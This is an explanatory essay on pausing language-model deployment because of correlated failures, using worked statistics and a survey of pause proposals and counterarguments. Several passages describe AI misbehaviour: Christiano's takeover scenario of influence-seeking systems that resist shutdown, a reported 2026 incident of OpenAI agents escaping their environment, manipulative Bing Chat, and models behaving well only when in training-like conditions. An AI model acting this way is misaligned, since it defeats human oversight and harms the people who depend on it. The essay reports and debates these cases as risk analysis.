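# Whether to pause large-scale deployment of language models: the argument from correlated failures

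## The warning of 2023 and the terms of the debate

In the spring of 2023 Jan Leike, who then led the alignment team at OpenAI, publicly suggested that people pause and think about whether it was wise to build large language models deep into the whole economy. A large language model (LLM, or "model" for short) is a system trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, code or actions. Alignment researchers try to make such systems do what people intend. Leike said that the technology was immature, that nobody understood how it worked, and that a society that integrated it everywhere without care could expect "a lot of correlated failures".

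Leike probably wrote the warning in mid-March 2023, about a month before Simon Willison (2023), a software developer, quoted it on his blog on 13 April. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #1* reproduced a tweet, likely the same warning, that Leike wrote a week before OpenAI announced plugins, the add-ons that connected ChatGPT to other software. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #5*, listed that announcement among the events of one week in late March.

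His wording was narrower than how people have since used it. He asked about deep integration across the economy. He did not ask anyone to stop training models or take ChatGPT offline. He also gave no length of time, and he made the failures conditional on carelessness. So people who want quite different policies can all cite him.

But the three reasons depend on one another. An immature technology used in only one office causes trouble only there. A widespread but well-understood technology, such as mains electricity, can still fail in many places at once, but engineers know most of the ways it fails and install generators where a failure would be serious. Leike worried about everybody depending on a system whose faults nobody can list in advance.

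The warning came from inside OpenAI, which sold the best-known models, and Leike stayed there for another year. He went on to lead its "Superalignment" team with Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. He resigned in May 2024, a couple of days after Sutskever announced his own departure. Fortune (2024) reported that Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, listed him among the staff of Anthropic, a rival developer, who signed a 2026 letter in favour of being able to set the pace of AI development.

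### How one model comes to serve many firms

A neural network is a very large web of simple numerical units. In the first stage of training, it takes in text one word at a time and assigns probabilities to the words that might come next. The training program then adjusts the connections between units so that the word that did come next would get a higher probability in a similar context. Samuel Bowman's *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) compares this to autocomplete. A network with only this training tends to continue a set of instructions instead of following them, so developers adapt it further. They word the input so that the natural continuation is the answer they want, train the network on good answers written by people, or strengthen and weaken particular behaviours according to human testers' judgments.

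No programmer writes the resulting behaviour as rules, which is why Leike could say of his own company's product that its makers did not understand it. Bowman, who worked at New York University and Anthropic, put the number of connections in a model in the hundreds of billions. He wrote that, as of early 2023, no technique could satisfactorily show what knowledge, reasoning or goals a model used to produce a given output. Developers could forecast a new model's average error at predicting text, often very precisely, from the amount of computation they spent on it, but they could not forecast which skills it would have. Researchers did not discover that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, could work through problems in written steps until several months after the public had broad access to it.

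Bowman's account also bears on the charge of immaturity. He wrote that no method of adaptation could guarantee appropriate behaviour in every plausible situation, and that early versions of Bing Chat had behaved in bizarre and manipulative ways even though Microsoft had tested the system extensively before launch. He thought the problem was getting easier in one way, because larger models pick up human concepts better and many control techniques work better on them, at least for simple tasks. But he also thought it was getting harder, because more capable models can better recognise the circumstances in which they were trained and may behave as expected only in those circumstances.

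Bowman presented these points as a summary of views that were reasonably common among the researchers who built the models, so Leike's first two claims were close to consensus in the industry in 2023. His third claim was a forecast about an economy that firms had only begun to build.

The forecast rests on how developers supply their models. In *Testimony of Sam Altman Before the US Senate*, OpenAI's chief executive said that people could use ChatGPT directly and that developers of other software could reach the same models through an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another. A bank that builds an assistant through the API holds no copy of the model. Its software sends the customer's question and the bank's own instructions to the model developer's servers, where the model runs, and receives text in return. An insurer and a hospital may be sending requests to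 the same model. The three products would look different because each firm had written its own instructions, but the same trained network would generate the responses for all of them.

When the developer changes that network, the products change with it, even if the bank hasn't changed its own code. Some developers let customers stay on a dated version for a while, which postpones the change. Customers are also affected when a developer withdraws a model. In March 2023 OpenAI gave only a few days' notice that it would shut off code-davinci-002, an older model on which many researchers relied. As thezvi pointed out, this would have disrupted active research projects and invalidated published research code. OpenAI backed down in part and kept access open for researchers. Little was at stake beyond some academic work, but a firm that runs its daily business through an API depends on the developer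 in the same way.

Other models are open-weight, which means that anyone can download and run a file of their parameters, the numbers set by training, so nobody can recall them. *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, gave the example of a four-gigabyte model based on Meta's LLaMA, in the same class as GPT-3, that ran on a 2020 MacBook Air. Neither a faulty update nor a repair can reach all copies of such a model overnight, but a flaw in the original file is in every copy.

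A model is integrated into a process when the process depends on it. A clerk who asks a chatbot to draft a letter only has access to a model, since she can write the letter herself if the chatbot is down. The plugins of March 2023 went further than access by letting ChatGPT browse the web, run code and operate programs such as Gmail and Salesforce. Previously, the Center for AI Safety noted in its newsletter, a person had to step in before the model's text led to any action. About a week later, Anthropic connected its own model to Zapier, a service that links more than 5,000 applications. The same newsletter summarised a paper from that spring. *GPTs are GPTs* estimated that 80 percent of American workers could use LLMs for at least a tenth of their tasks, and that plugin-like tools would raise the share of potentially exposed jobs from 14 to 46 percent. These estimates describe possible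 rather than actual use, but they give an idea of what "everywhere in the economy" might have meant to a reader at the time.

### Three routes to correlated failure

Failures are correlated when they occur together more often than they would if they were independent. Suppose that two clinics each misread one referral letter in a hundred. If their errors are independent, both will misread the same letter about once in ten thousand. If they use the same software, and it misreads the same letters at both clinics, both will misread about one letter in a hundred. Each clinic is as accurate as before, so an audit of either one would find nothing new. But if the first clinic misreads a patient's letter, and the patient goes to the second to have the reading checked, the second will now make the same mistake.

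Failures can coincide for several reasons, and Leike did not say which he had in mind. The simplest is a common cause, meaning a single fault, input or event that makes many systems fail at once. For example, an outage or a bad update at a developer would cause failures in every product that sends its requests there.

In a cascade, one system's failure triggers the next. A train breaks down on a single-track line, the train behind it waits, and passengers miss their connections at a junction where all the equipment works. Models can pass errors along similarly. If one firm's model puts a wrong figure into a report, and another firm's model uses the report to place an order, the second firm has a problem even though the two firms share no supplier.

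Separate models may also behave alike. Pupils at different schools who learned from the same faulty textbook will give the same wrong answer in an exam, even though they didn't copy and no event links them. Rival developers train on overlapping collections of text and use similar methods, so their models might go wrong on the same inputs, though how often they do has to be measured. An economy in which many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models that behave alike, is usually called a monoculture.

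The routes need to be considered separately because a precaution against one can be useless against another. A contract with a second supplier helps a firm when the first supplier's servers go down, but not when both suppliers' models misjudge the same loan application. A person who checks each report before it triggers an order can stop a cascade, but has nothing to check during an outage. Similarly, a long record of outages, however bad, is not evidence that different models make the same mistakes.

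### What a pause could mean

People have used the word "pause" for very different measures. One is a halt to new public releases. Existing products stay on sale and training continues, and unless the halt also covers internal use, the developer can keep using its newest model internally, which is also a form of deployment. Another is a halt to new integration in high-stakes uses, such as hospital triage or payment systems. This restricts the firms that adopt models as much as those that make them, and it doesn't affect ordinary chatbots. Of all the measures, it is the closest to what Leike described. Both are deployment pauses, which are temporary stops to new releases or new integration, whether or not training continues.

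Withdrawing systems already in use is a harsher step, since people usually depend on them by then. Whether it does harm depends largely on the fallback, meaning a working way to do the task if the model fails or is withdrawn. Some institutions took this step early, when few people had much to lose. The Center for AI Safety reported in its first newsletter that J.P. Morgan, New York City's public schools and Italy had banned ChatGPT.

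A development pause is a temporary stop to training more capable models. It need not affect products already on the market. OpenAI made a partial pause of this kind in the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The company paused parts of its frontier-model development after its agents, models that act on their own over many steps, escaped their intended environment and compromised the AI platform Hugging Face.

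The best-known call for a pause belongs in this last group. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said that it was not calling for a pause on AI development in general, although people often remember it as a call to stop AI altogether. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the laboratories could not agree on it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, that made systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for lasting institutions and rules, including new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, and liability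 for harm that AI causes.

The letter and Leike's warning partly agree about the problem. The signatories, who included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell as well as Elon Musk, wrote of systems that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control, and they complained of a race to deploy these systems as well as develop them. But their central request was about training. A company could have built GPT-4 into all its processes the next morning and still complied with the letter. A development pause limits deployment only indirectly and after a delay, once companies have no stronger models left to release.

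No such pause followed, though The Guardian (2023) reported in September that the letter had gathered more than 30,000 signatures. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, said he had not expected it to stop the companies, which he described as caught in a "race to the bottom".

In an early reply, the newsletter AI Snake Oil disputed the letter's account of where the danger lay, arguing that new risks would arise mainly from plugins and the thousands of applications into which firms were already embedding LLMs. This is close to Leike's concern about integration, but the newsletter concluded that containing the models was a "non-starter" and that product safety and consumer protection law, applied use by use, offered a better framework.

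People hold similar positions on deployment today. Some favour a pause until models are better understood. Others would continue, usually by iterative deployment, which means releasing models in steps so that developers and users can find and correct problems in use. A third group would allow deployment in general but restrict it, or require a fallback, where failure would do the most harm. Much of the disagreement is about facts: whether different models make the same mistakes in practice, whether shared mistakes harm a whole system or stay local and reparable, whether a pause would bring the missing understanding, and what was lost through earlier halts in AI and other fields and how long those halts lasted.

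## The case for pausing deployment

Leike gave his warning in a few sentences and left most of the reasoning to his readers. Written out in full, the argument for a pause runs roughly like this:

1. Firms and public bodies are building models into many of their processes.
2. A few models serve most of those processes, or the models that serve them behave alike.
3. Nobody can predict when or how these models will fail.
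4. Failures that happen together do more harm than the same number of failures scattered over time.
5. Integration is hard to undo.
6. Waiting prevents more harm, on average, than it costs.

If all six statements hold, a deployment pause is the sensible choice. The last statement is especially important because it assumes that something improves during the pause, without which the pause would only delay the same risk. Researchers might learn to explain the models, for example, or firms might build fallbacks.

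### Many processes, few models, unpredictable faults

The claim that language models are widespread is easy to support if it means only that many people use them. *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023), a complaint by the Center for AI and Digital Policy to the US Federal Trade Commission, already cited plugins for travel, finance and shopping. But the argument requires that users depend on the models, and the number of users doesn't measure that.

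People who know the industry well disagree about where dependence on language models begins. In *The best simple argument for Pausing AI?* (2025), Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a long-standing critic of the industry's claims for LLMs, suggested a pause in safety-critical fields. In the comments, boazbarak doubted that companies had started deploying models in such fields. Another commenter, sjadler, pointed to the heavy use of OpenAI's models in healthcare. boazbarak replied that a doctor or patient who asks a chatbot a question still makes the decision, which is quite different from connecting a model to a surgical robot. Firms have since given models far more work to do on their own, so some of these examples may be out of date, but asking who makes the decision is still a useful test of dependence.

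Only a few companies can afford to train a leading model. CAIDP quoted a warning that a handful of firms with the necessary resources would determine the course of the technology. But having few developers does not necessarily mean that models will fail together, and the argument is weak where they seldom do. A developer usually sells several models at once, its customers add their own checks, and rival models may fail on different inputs.

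OpenAI itself supplied much of the evidence that models are unpredictable. In the System Card, a safety document published with GPT-4, it described its safety measures as limited and brittle and warned that new abilities often emerge in more powerful models. CAIDP quoted both passages and complained that OpenAI had released the product anyway.

The premise that a model's failures can't be predicted is too strong if taken literally. An insurer can't predict which house will burn down but knows roughly how many will, and a bank can run a model on ten thousand old letters to find out how often it misreads one. But the bank can't learn from this test how likely a thousand banks are to misread their letters on the same morning. The argument for a pause only requires that the chance of such simultaneous failures is unknown, which is easier to defend.

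Some of Marcus's commenters objected that people don't follow rules reliably either. One of them, ACCount, wrote that organisations still rely on people because they set up systems in which many people check one another's work, and that they could do the same with models. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands perfection. But it assumes that the checkers fail independently, and the case for a pause is based on the concern that they may not, since copies of one model may all miss the same thing.

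### A thousand firms and one common cause

Suppose 1,000 firms use language models and each has a 1 percent chance of a serious failure on any given day. If the failures are independent, an average of 10 firms fail each day. The daily count typically strays from that average by about 3, which is the standard deviation (the square root of 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99). A day with 20 or more failures happens about once a year, and a day with 50 or more almost never happens.

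If a tenth of each firm's 1 percent daily chance of failure instead comes from one common cause, such as a bad update from a developer they all use, there is a 0.1 percent chance each day that every firm fails at once. Each firm's separate faults make up the rest of its 1 percent. Each firm is as reliable as before, and the average is still 10 failures a day, but the standard deviation is now about 31.

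Even that figure is misleading, because hardly any day is 31 failures away from the average. On 999 days out of 1,000, about 9 firms fail, slightly fewer than before, and on the remaining day all 1,000 do. An observer would struggle to tell the two situations apart, because there is about a 69 percent chance that a year passes without the common fault. A good first year with a widely used model is therefore weak evidence that it has no such fault.

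The general formula is a standard result about averages. Score each firm 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't. Let s² be the variance of one firm's score (the square of its standard deviation, here 0.0099), r the correlation between any two firms' scores, and N the number of firms. The variance of the total is the sum of N separate variances plus a contribution of r × s² from each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of firms. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average score, which is the share of firms that fail:

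variance of the average = s²[(1 − r)/N + r]

If r is zero, only s²/N remains, and it shrinks as more firms join. This is why insurers like to have many customers. In the example with the common cause, r is about 0.1, and the part of the variance equal to s² × r, the correlation floor, stays the same however many firms there are. Increasing the number of firms from 1,000 to 100,000 would reduce the standard deviation of the share that fails from 0.3 to 0.03 percentage points if faults were independent. With the common cause, it would stay at about 3.1 points.

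If every failure does the same amount of harm, correlated and independent failures do the same total harm in the long run, and correlation only changes when that harm occurs. Correlation raises expected harm only if harm grows faster than the number of failures.

Failures might do more harm when they happen together, partly because repair capacity is limited. Suppose an economy has 1,000 firms and enough engineers to repair 50 a day. When faults are independent, the engineers fix nearly every firm on the day it fails, and the economy loses about 10 firm-days of work per day. Now suppose that separate faults cause only 9 firm-days of loss per day, but a shared fault stops all 1,000 firms at once every 1,000 days. The last firms to be repaired wait 20 days, and the shared fault causes a total loss of 10,500 firm-days, or an average of 10.5 per day. The average loss from all faults nearly doubles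 to 19.5 firm-days per day, although the average number of failures hasn't changed. Customers also have fewer alternatives in a shared failure, since they can go to another bank when theirs is down but not when every bank is down.

The average loss also depends on the number of models. Suppose five developers serve 200 firms each, and each developer is as likely to send out a bad update as before, independently of the others. Shared faults then occur five times as often, but the engineers clear each one in four days. The average loss from shared faults falls from 10.5 firm-days a day to 2.5, even though no firm has become more reliable.

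The premise that joint failures do more harm is weakest when a single fix can end all the failures. A developer can withdraw a bad update, and all 1,000 firms may be working again within the hour, whereas 1,000 unrelated faults would need 1,000 separate diagnoses. In that case joint failures do less harm than scattered ones. The argument is stronger for damage that a repair can't reverse, such as payments already sent or patients already discharged from a hospital.

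### When waiting pays

The choice between pausing and continuing comes down to an inequality. A pause pays if

(p0 − p1)L > bT

where p0 is the chance of disaster without the pause, p1 the chance with it, L the loss in a disaster, b the benefit that people forgo in each month of the pause, and T its length in months. To take some invented figures, suppose that a disaster would cost $3 trillion and that a six-month pause costs $10 billion a month. The pause then costs $60 billion, so it has to lower the chance of disaster by more than 2 percentage points. Lowering it from 5 percent to 2 percent would be enough, but lowering it from 5 to 4 would not.

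Only the difference between p0, the chance of disaster without a pause, and the chance with one matters here, although arguments about pauses often focus on p0. Somebody who thinks disaster very likely may still have no reason to pause if a pause would leave it just as likely. Both chances have to cover the same years, because otherwise a pause that only postpones a disaster looks as if it prevents one.

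The probabilities that people usually quote are of little help in deciding whether to pause deployment. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams, cites Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent. His figure isn't specific to correlated failures, and it doesn't show how much a pause would reduce the risk.

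OpenAI asked expert forecasters how the timing and publicity of GPT-4's release might affect the race between developers. In the passage that CAIDP quoted from the System Card, the forecasters predicted that delaying the release by another six months would reduce the race's acceleration, as would a quieter announcement. This is some evidence that a pause in deployment can change developers' behaviour even if training continues. But the forecasters weren't considering correlated failures, so they didn't estimate p0 − p1.

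If the loss L from a disaster is large enough, almost any reduction in the chance of disaster will justify a pause. The article in Common Dreams comes close to arguing this. Liability insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume that somebody can pay for the harm afterwards. Nobody can pay for a catastrophe, so control has to come before deployment. This is a good reason not to rely entirely on the courts, but as an argument for a pause it would apply to almost any new technology, because people can imagine a catastrophe for almost all of them. An advocate of a pause still has to show that it would significantly lower the chance of disaster.

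The inequality also leaves out the possibility that a government may be unable to reverse deployment, whereas it can still deploy later if it waits. Suppose that a country is deciding whether to build language models into its benefit offices. Deployment has an 80 percent chance of gaining the country $10 million a year for ten years and a 20 percent chance of losing it $30 million a year. The table gives the ten-year totals in millions of dollars.

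| Choice | Goes well (80%) | Goes badly (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate now, with no way back | 100 | −300 | 20 |
| Wait a year, find out which case holds, then decide | 90 | 0 | 72 |
| Wait a year, find out nothing, then integrate with no way back | 90 | −270 | 18 |
| Integrate now, withdraw after a year if it goes badly | 100 | −30 | 74 |

Waiting for the answer is worth 72, compared with an average gain of 20 from integrating at once. Economists call the difference of 52 option value, the value of keeping a choice open. It disappears if the government learns nothing during the year. If the offices can drop the models after one bad year, going ahead is slightly better than waiting, because the country collects the first year's gains when things go well. So this part of the case works only if integration is hard to reverse and people can learn what they need to know without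 integrating first.

Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, made the argument about reversal in a tweet that CAIDP quoted. He wrote that social media became impossible to regulate once it was entangled with elections, journalism and children's identities. Society should therefore set safeguards "*before* AI gets entangled, rather than after". "Impossible" is an exaggeration, since the European Union had adopted its Digital Services Act a few months earlier, though long after the platforms had grown. In a comment on Marcus's post, peterbarnett added that states might come to rely on AI economically or militarily and keep it simply because removing it would be too inconvenient.

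Developers can also make financial commitments that make it harder for them to pause. According to Common Dreams, Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80 percent of it non-cancellable. Commitments that large give a company a strong incentive to keep selling, even if its safety researchers advise against it.

Some uses of language models are harder to undo than others. A firm that uses a model to draft letters can stop tomorrow, but a hospital that has dismissed its records clerks may need a year to find and train new ones. The premise that integration is hard to undo holds for processes that have lost their fallback and is mostly false for the rest, so some people think the remedy should be a fallback rather than a pause.

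### A failure from which society cannot recover

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, described the extreme case four years before Leike's warning, in *What failure looks like* (paulfchristiano, 2019). In his version, society hands over more and more of its work to many useful systems, until it could no longer recover from a "correlated automation failure". He wanted this to replace the familiar picture of a single malicious machine that takes its makers by surprise.

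In Christiano's explanation, developers try out enormous numbers of ways a system might make decisions and keep those that score well. Some of these may amount to seeking influence, as a corrupt bureaucrat or a company obsessed with growth does. Such a system would score well in training because performing well gets it more influence. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such systems, but he thought it very plausible that it would by default.

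In this scenario, the systems are useful and look harmless for a long time. Occasionally there is a scandal, such as an automated company disappearing with people's money, or an automated police system seizing resources and resisting when officials try to shut it down. People understand the problem in general terms, but they disagree about how serious it is, and precautions are expensive. If people are good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade everyone to act.

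Meanwhile, society grows more dependent on automated systems. Christiano argued that once it can no longer recover from a joint failure, influence-seeking systems have less incentive to behave, because they stand to gain more from what they will control after the catastrophe. He expected the failure to come at a time of weakness, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems go wrong in response to the initial shock and amplify it. More systems then face conditions unlike those in their training and fail as well, while frightened people make mistakes. People can rebuild after an ordinary disaster, but this one would leave them with powerful systems that they probably couldn't get rid of.

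The scenario contains two claims that readers can accept separately. The first is that a shock can set off a cascade among automated systems, which requires no hidden motives and is close to what Leike described. The second is that some of the systems would exploit the breakdown, which is why Christiano thought it might be permanent. He didn't call for a deployment pause in the essay, but he wrote that unaided humans could hardly withstand such a failure without a large and deliberate effort to reduce their dependence on brittle machines, and that this effort might be very expensive. In the comments, he said his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

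Richard Ngo objected that the systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose, so they would police one another. He compared the scenario to every national leader launching a coup on the same day. The world might not recover, but that doesn't make such coups likely. Wei Dai replied that no elaborate coordination was necessary, since many military commanders became warlords at around the same time in China's warlord era. A system might also expect to gain more from a catastrophe than from following the rules, for example if it predicted that people would otherwise take back its influence. Ngo answered that this depended on how much power each system had. Coordination seemed difficult if each had about as much as a company and fairly easy if each had as much as a country.

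A related objection came from niplav, who thought that systems of different abilities would struggle to turn at the same moment. Each would have an incentive to move early, and early attempts would alert people to the danger. Tobias Baumann pointed out that people and companies have always sought influence, that societies usually keep them in check to some degree, and that advanced AI might make it easier or harder to do so. Jan Kulveit suggested that influence-seeking might take extra computation, in which case developers could partly suppress it by penalising systems for using more of it.

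Donald Hobson's objection bears most directly on deployment. He considered systems that learn by trial and error, which would have to cause several public outcries before they learned to avoid them. People would study these failures and become more cautious about where they used such systems. This is in effect an argument for iterative deployment. It is persuasive for faults that show up often and on a small scale, but less so for a fault like the one in the example of the thousand firms, which stays invisible on nearly every day and then affects everyone.

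Ngo later reread the essay and lowered his confidence in the scenario because he found it too vague. Christiano hadn't explained what the failing systems would be doing, or how a recoverable shock differed from one society couldn't survive. Ngo asked, for instance, whether AI would need to control armies or only basic infrastructure. This may be the most damaging objection to the case for a pause. If nobody can describe the point of no return, nobody can tell how close society is to it, and a government couldn't decide when to stop integration. A list of essential services that couldn't run for a week without models would be a first step toward defining that point.

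### Who has asked for a halt to deployment

The Future of Life Institute's letter, which asked for a pause in training, is much better known than any request to halt deployment, but one such request came earlier. In *Is it time to hit the pause button on AI?*, published on 26 February 2023, Marcus and the Canadian member of parliament Michelle Rempel Garner set out three options for governments: trust the companies to regulate themselves, ban the new kinds of AI altogether, or allow controlled research while pausing large-scale deployment until there was an effective safety framework. They chose the third. They counted the rapid release of open-ended chatbots to hundreds of millions of people as large-scale deployment.

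They took medicine as their template, where a new drug goes through small trials and then larger ones before regulators approve it. They also mentioned thalidomide as a product that loose oversight had let through. In slides from May 2023, Marcus later proposed an approval process like the US Food and Drug Administration's before widespread deployment, with audits afterwards. Staged trials are good at finding harm that appears in a certain share of patients, because a few thousand patients are a fair sample of the rest. They are less suited to finding correlated failures. A trial in twenty hospitals can measure how often a model makes mistakes, but it can't show what happens when every hospital uses that model and the developer changes it overnight.

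CAIDP filed its complaint on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after the release of GPT-4. It asked the FTC to "halt further commercial deployment of GPT by OpenAI", and to require independent assessment and compliance with the agency's AI guidance before any future deployment. It also asked for assessment throughout a product's life, a public system for reporting incidents, and rules for the generative AI market. Meyer (2023) reported in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT faces U.S. FTC complaint* that the filing was part of a coordinated effort by civil society groups, which were also calling on European regulators to act.

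CAIDP cited the Future of Life Institute's letter when it told the FTC that many leading experts had just called for a suspension of further LLM deployment. This misdescribed the letter, which CAIDP's president, Marc Rotenberg, had signed. It is an early example of how easily people confuse a pause in deployment with a pause in training.

CAIDP's complaint rested on consumer law. Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Like the break-even condition, this test weighs harm against benefit. But the harms CAIDP listed, such as bias, deception, loss of privacy and danger to children, would count even if each user suffered them separately. Marcus and Rempel Garner also wrote mainly about misinformation, manipulation and careless releases. Neither document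 makes correlated failure its main ground for a halt, so the two lend little support to the premise that correlated failures are worse than scattered ones.

The FTC opened an investigation of OpenAI, as RTTNews reported in July 2023 in *U.S. FTC launches inquiry into OpenAI's compliance with consumer protection laws*. OpenAI kept releasing new models.

Others have asked for more than CAIDP did, or for something more specific. Sutcliffe (2023), in *Large language models don't need a pause on research*, called for an immediate product recall. This would have taken LLMs away from people already using them, whereas CAIDP wanted to stop only further deployment. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) asked the FTC to act against OpenAI again. It included the connections that other companies build through OpenAI's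 API, which brings it closer to Leike's worry about integration. In August 2025, according to Public Citizen (2025), a coalition made a narrower request, urging the US government's budget office to block federal adoption of a single model, xAI's Grok.

Marcus has narrowed his own proposal. His June 2025 post opens with "Not saying we should pause AI". He argued that a system that can't reliably follow rules shouldn't run armies or infrastructure, and cited OpenAI's model o3, which struggled to follow the rules of chess even though it could explain them. So perhaps, he wrote, society should pause the widespread rollout of generative AI in safety-critical fields until it follows rules much more reliably. Developers have released far stronger models since, so o3's chess isn't a guide to current systems, but people can still test whether a model follows rules reliably. "Until an effective framework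 exists" is a much harder condition for a regulator to apply, and without a clear end point nobody can estimate T, the length of the pause.

Cole Wyeth replied that, by this reasoning, developers should carry on until their models could follow rules. Another commenter, yrimon, argued that a strict enough limit on deployment would also pause development, because building the most capable models no longer makes commercial sense if they are so dangerous that even their developers should hardly use them internally. By October 2025 Marcus was suggesting that customers could act without waiting for governments, by refusing to use AI until companies dealt with problems such as hallucination, in which models state false things as fact (Zuckerman, 2025, *Govern or be governed*).

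Some of the people most alarmed about AI do not want to pause deployment. Ralston (2026), in *Stop!*, pleaded with developers to halt work on AI that rapidly improves itself, because a model might take control permanently. He also wrote that the benefits of today's models were only beginning to reach people, and that society should work on spreading the technology it already has. Halting this research while deployment continues is close to the opposite of what Leike's warning implies.

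## The case for continuing to deploy

Many people who want deployment to continue agree with Leike that models fail and that nobody fully understands them, but they doubt that a pause is the right response. Several of their arguments would still hold even if he were right about correlated failures.

### Release in steps

Developers argue for iterative deployment on the grounds that people find a model's faults by using it, so they should start using it while little depends on it. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety*, published on 5 April 2023, a few weeks after Leike's warning, is an early statement of this argument. The company had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before release, but it wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". It therefore releases a model to a gradually growing group, watches what people do with it, and changes the model or the rules in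 response. Because customers reach the model through its servers, OpenAI can see misuse and act on it. Earlier, after two years of giving developers access to its models, OpenAI had reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most.

OpenAI went further in *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement published after it released its o1 model in late 2024. It had once expected AI to become transformative in a single leap, and at first held back GPT-2, a much weaker model, for fear of misuse. It now expects a long series of gradually more useful systems, and developers learn from each one how to make the next one safe. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI called its former caution "disproportionate" in an earlier version, which thezvi quoted in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, but later changed the word to the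 milder "outsized". It also accepts that some risks may become unacceptable, in which case it might restrict a model to trusted users or controlled settings.

A supporter of a pause would answer that these steps are increases in capability, whereas the danger of correlated failure grows with the number of people who depend on the models. A new version may be only slightly more capable than the last and still reach every customer on the same day. Some faults can't appear while few people use a model. If ten investment firms use a model that misreads a certain kind of company report, their orders hardly move the share price. If a thousand do, they may cause a crash, which nobody could have predicted by watching the first ten.

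OpenAI's safeguards raise a similar problem. The company layers several defences so that an incident would require all of them to fail. Three filters that each miss one bad output in ten will together miss one in a thousand if they fail independently, but one in ten if they all miss the same ones. OpenAI uses its own models for some moderation decisions, so it can't assume its defences fail independently.

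### Slow adoption in serious work

A pause is redundant if firms and public bodies already hold back where mistakes would be serious. The best-known case that they do is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. A method can improve suddenly, but somebody then has to turn it into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to change their routines. Factories took nearly forty years to gain much from electric power, because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work.

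Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety concerns slow adoption further in consequential work. They collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques, and none used transformers, the type of network behind LLMs. Regulators enforce some of this caution, for example through the FDA's supervision of medical devices. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to give a system serious responsibilities only after it has proved reliable in less critical ones.

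*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) places the danger in much the same place as Leike did. It argues that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when developers build it, which gives institutions many chances to intervene. The guide treats this as a reason to worry less about the speed of development, but a supporter of a pause on integration could cite the same point.

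The AI Futures Project, whose forecasters expect AI to transform the world within about a decade, disputed the forecast of slow adoption. Its response, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, was written by Scott Alexander, who also co-wrote the project's scenario *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the response mostly talked past them. But the two camps agreed on more than either had expected. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predicted that industries would hand over tasks fairly gradually until AI could match the best people at virtually everything. They also agreed that no current AI should control critical systems on its own. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) still defended the normal technology framework, but made an exception for discontinuities such as self-improving AI.

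If hospitals and power companies already refuse to hand over critical decisions, a rule against doing so would burden them very little. The rule would matter if they became less cautious, which they are under commercial pressure to do. A former governor of India's central bank, writing in Mint in November 2026, agreed that mainstream businesses were adopting AI slowly. But he pointed out that Anthropic had launched a joint venture to place its engineers inside other companies and increase their use of AI. If some banks get much better chatbots that way, the rest will have to follow. He concluded that society wasn't ready for a large-scale rollout.

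The list of 50 uses also leaves out much of what people now do with language models. It covers formal systems that predict what individuals will do, so a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion wouldn't appear on it. Slow adoption doesn't prevent a monoculture either. If every hospital takes twenty years to install a model and they all choose the same one, they end up just as exposed to a common fault, though with more time to prepare.

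### People and older software err together too

Replacing people with models adds correlated failure only if people fail more independently than models do, and people often fail together. For decades, doctors in many countries advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, a position researchers later linked to cot death. The doctors had learned from similar books and followed the same experts. Investors copy one another, and firms in the same trade buy software from the same few suppliers. Automated trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Narayanan and Kapoor cite it as a case where regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too fast, and let automated trading continue.

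The fair comparison is between a model and whoever or whatever did the job before. Suppose that the clerks in a benefit office make a serious mistake on 2 percent of days, and that the correlation between any two offices is 0.05 because they all use the same manual. Suppose also that a model would make a serious mistake on only 1 percent of days, but with a correlation of 0.3. With a very large number of offices, the standard deviation of the share making a serious mistake on a given day is the square root of s² × r, where s is the standard deviation for a single office and r is the correlation. This is about 3.1 percentage points with the clerks and 5.4 with the model. The model would halve the number of serious mistakes but make the bad days worse. If its correlation were below about 0.1, it would be better on both counts.

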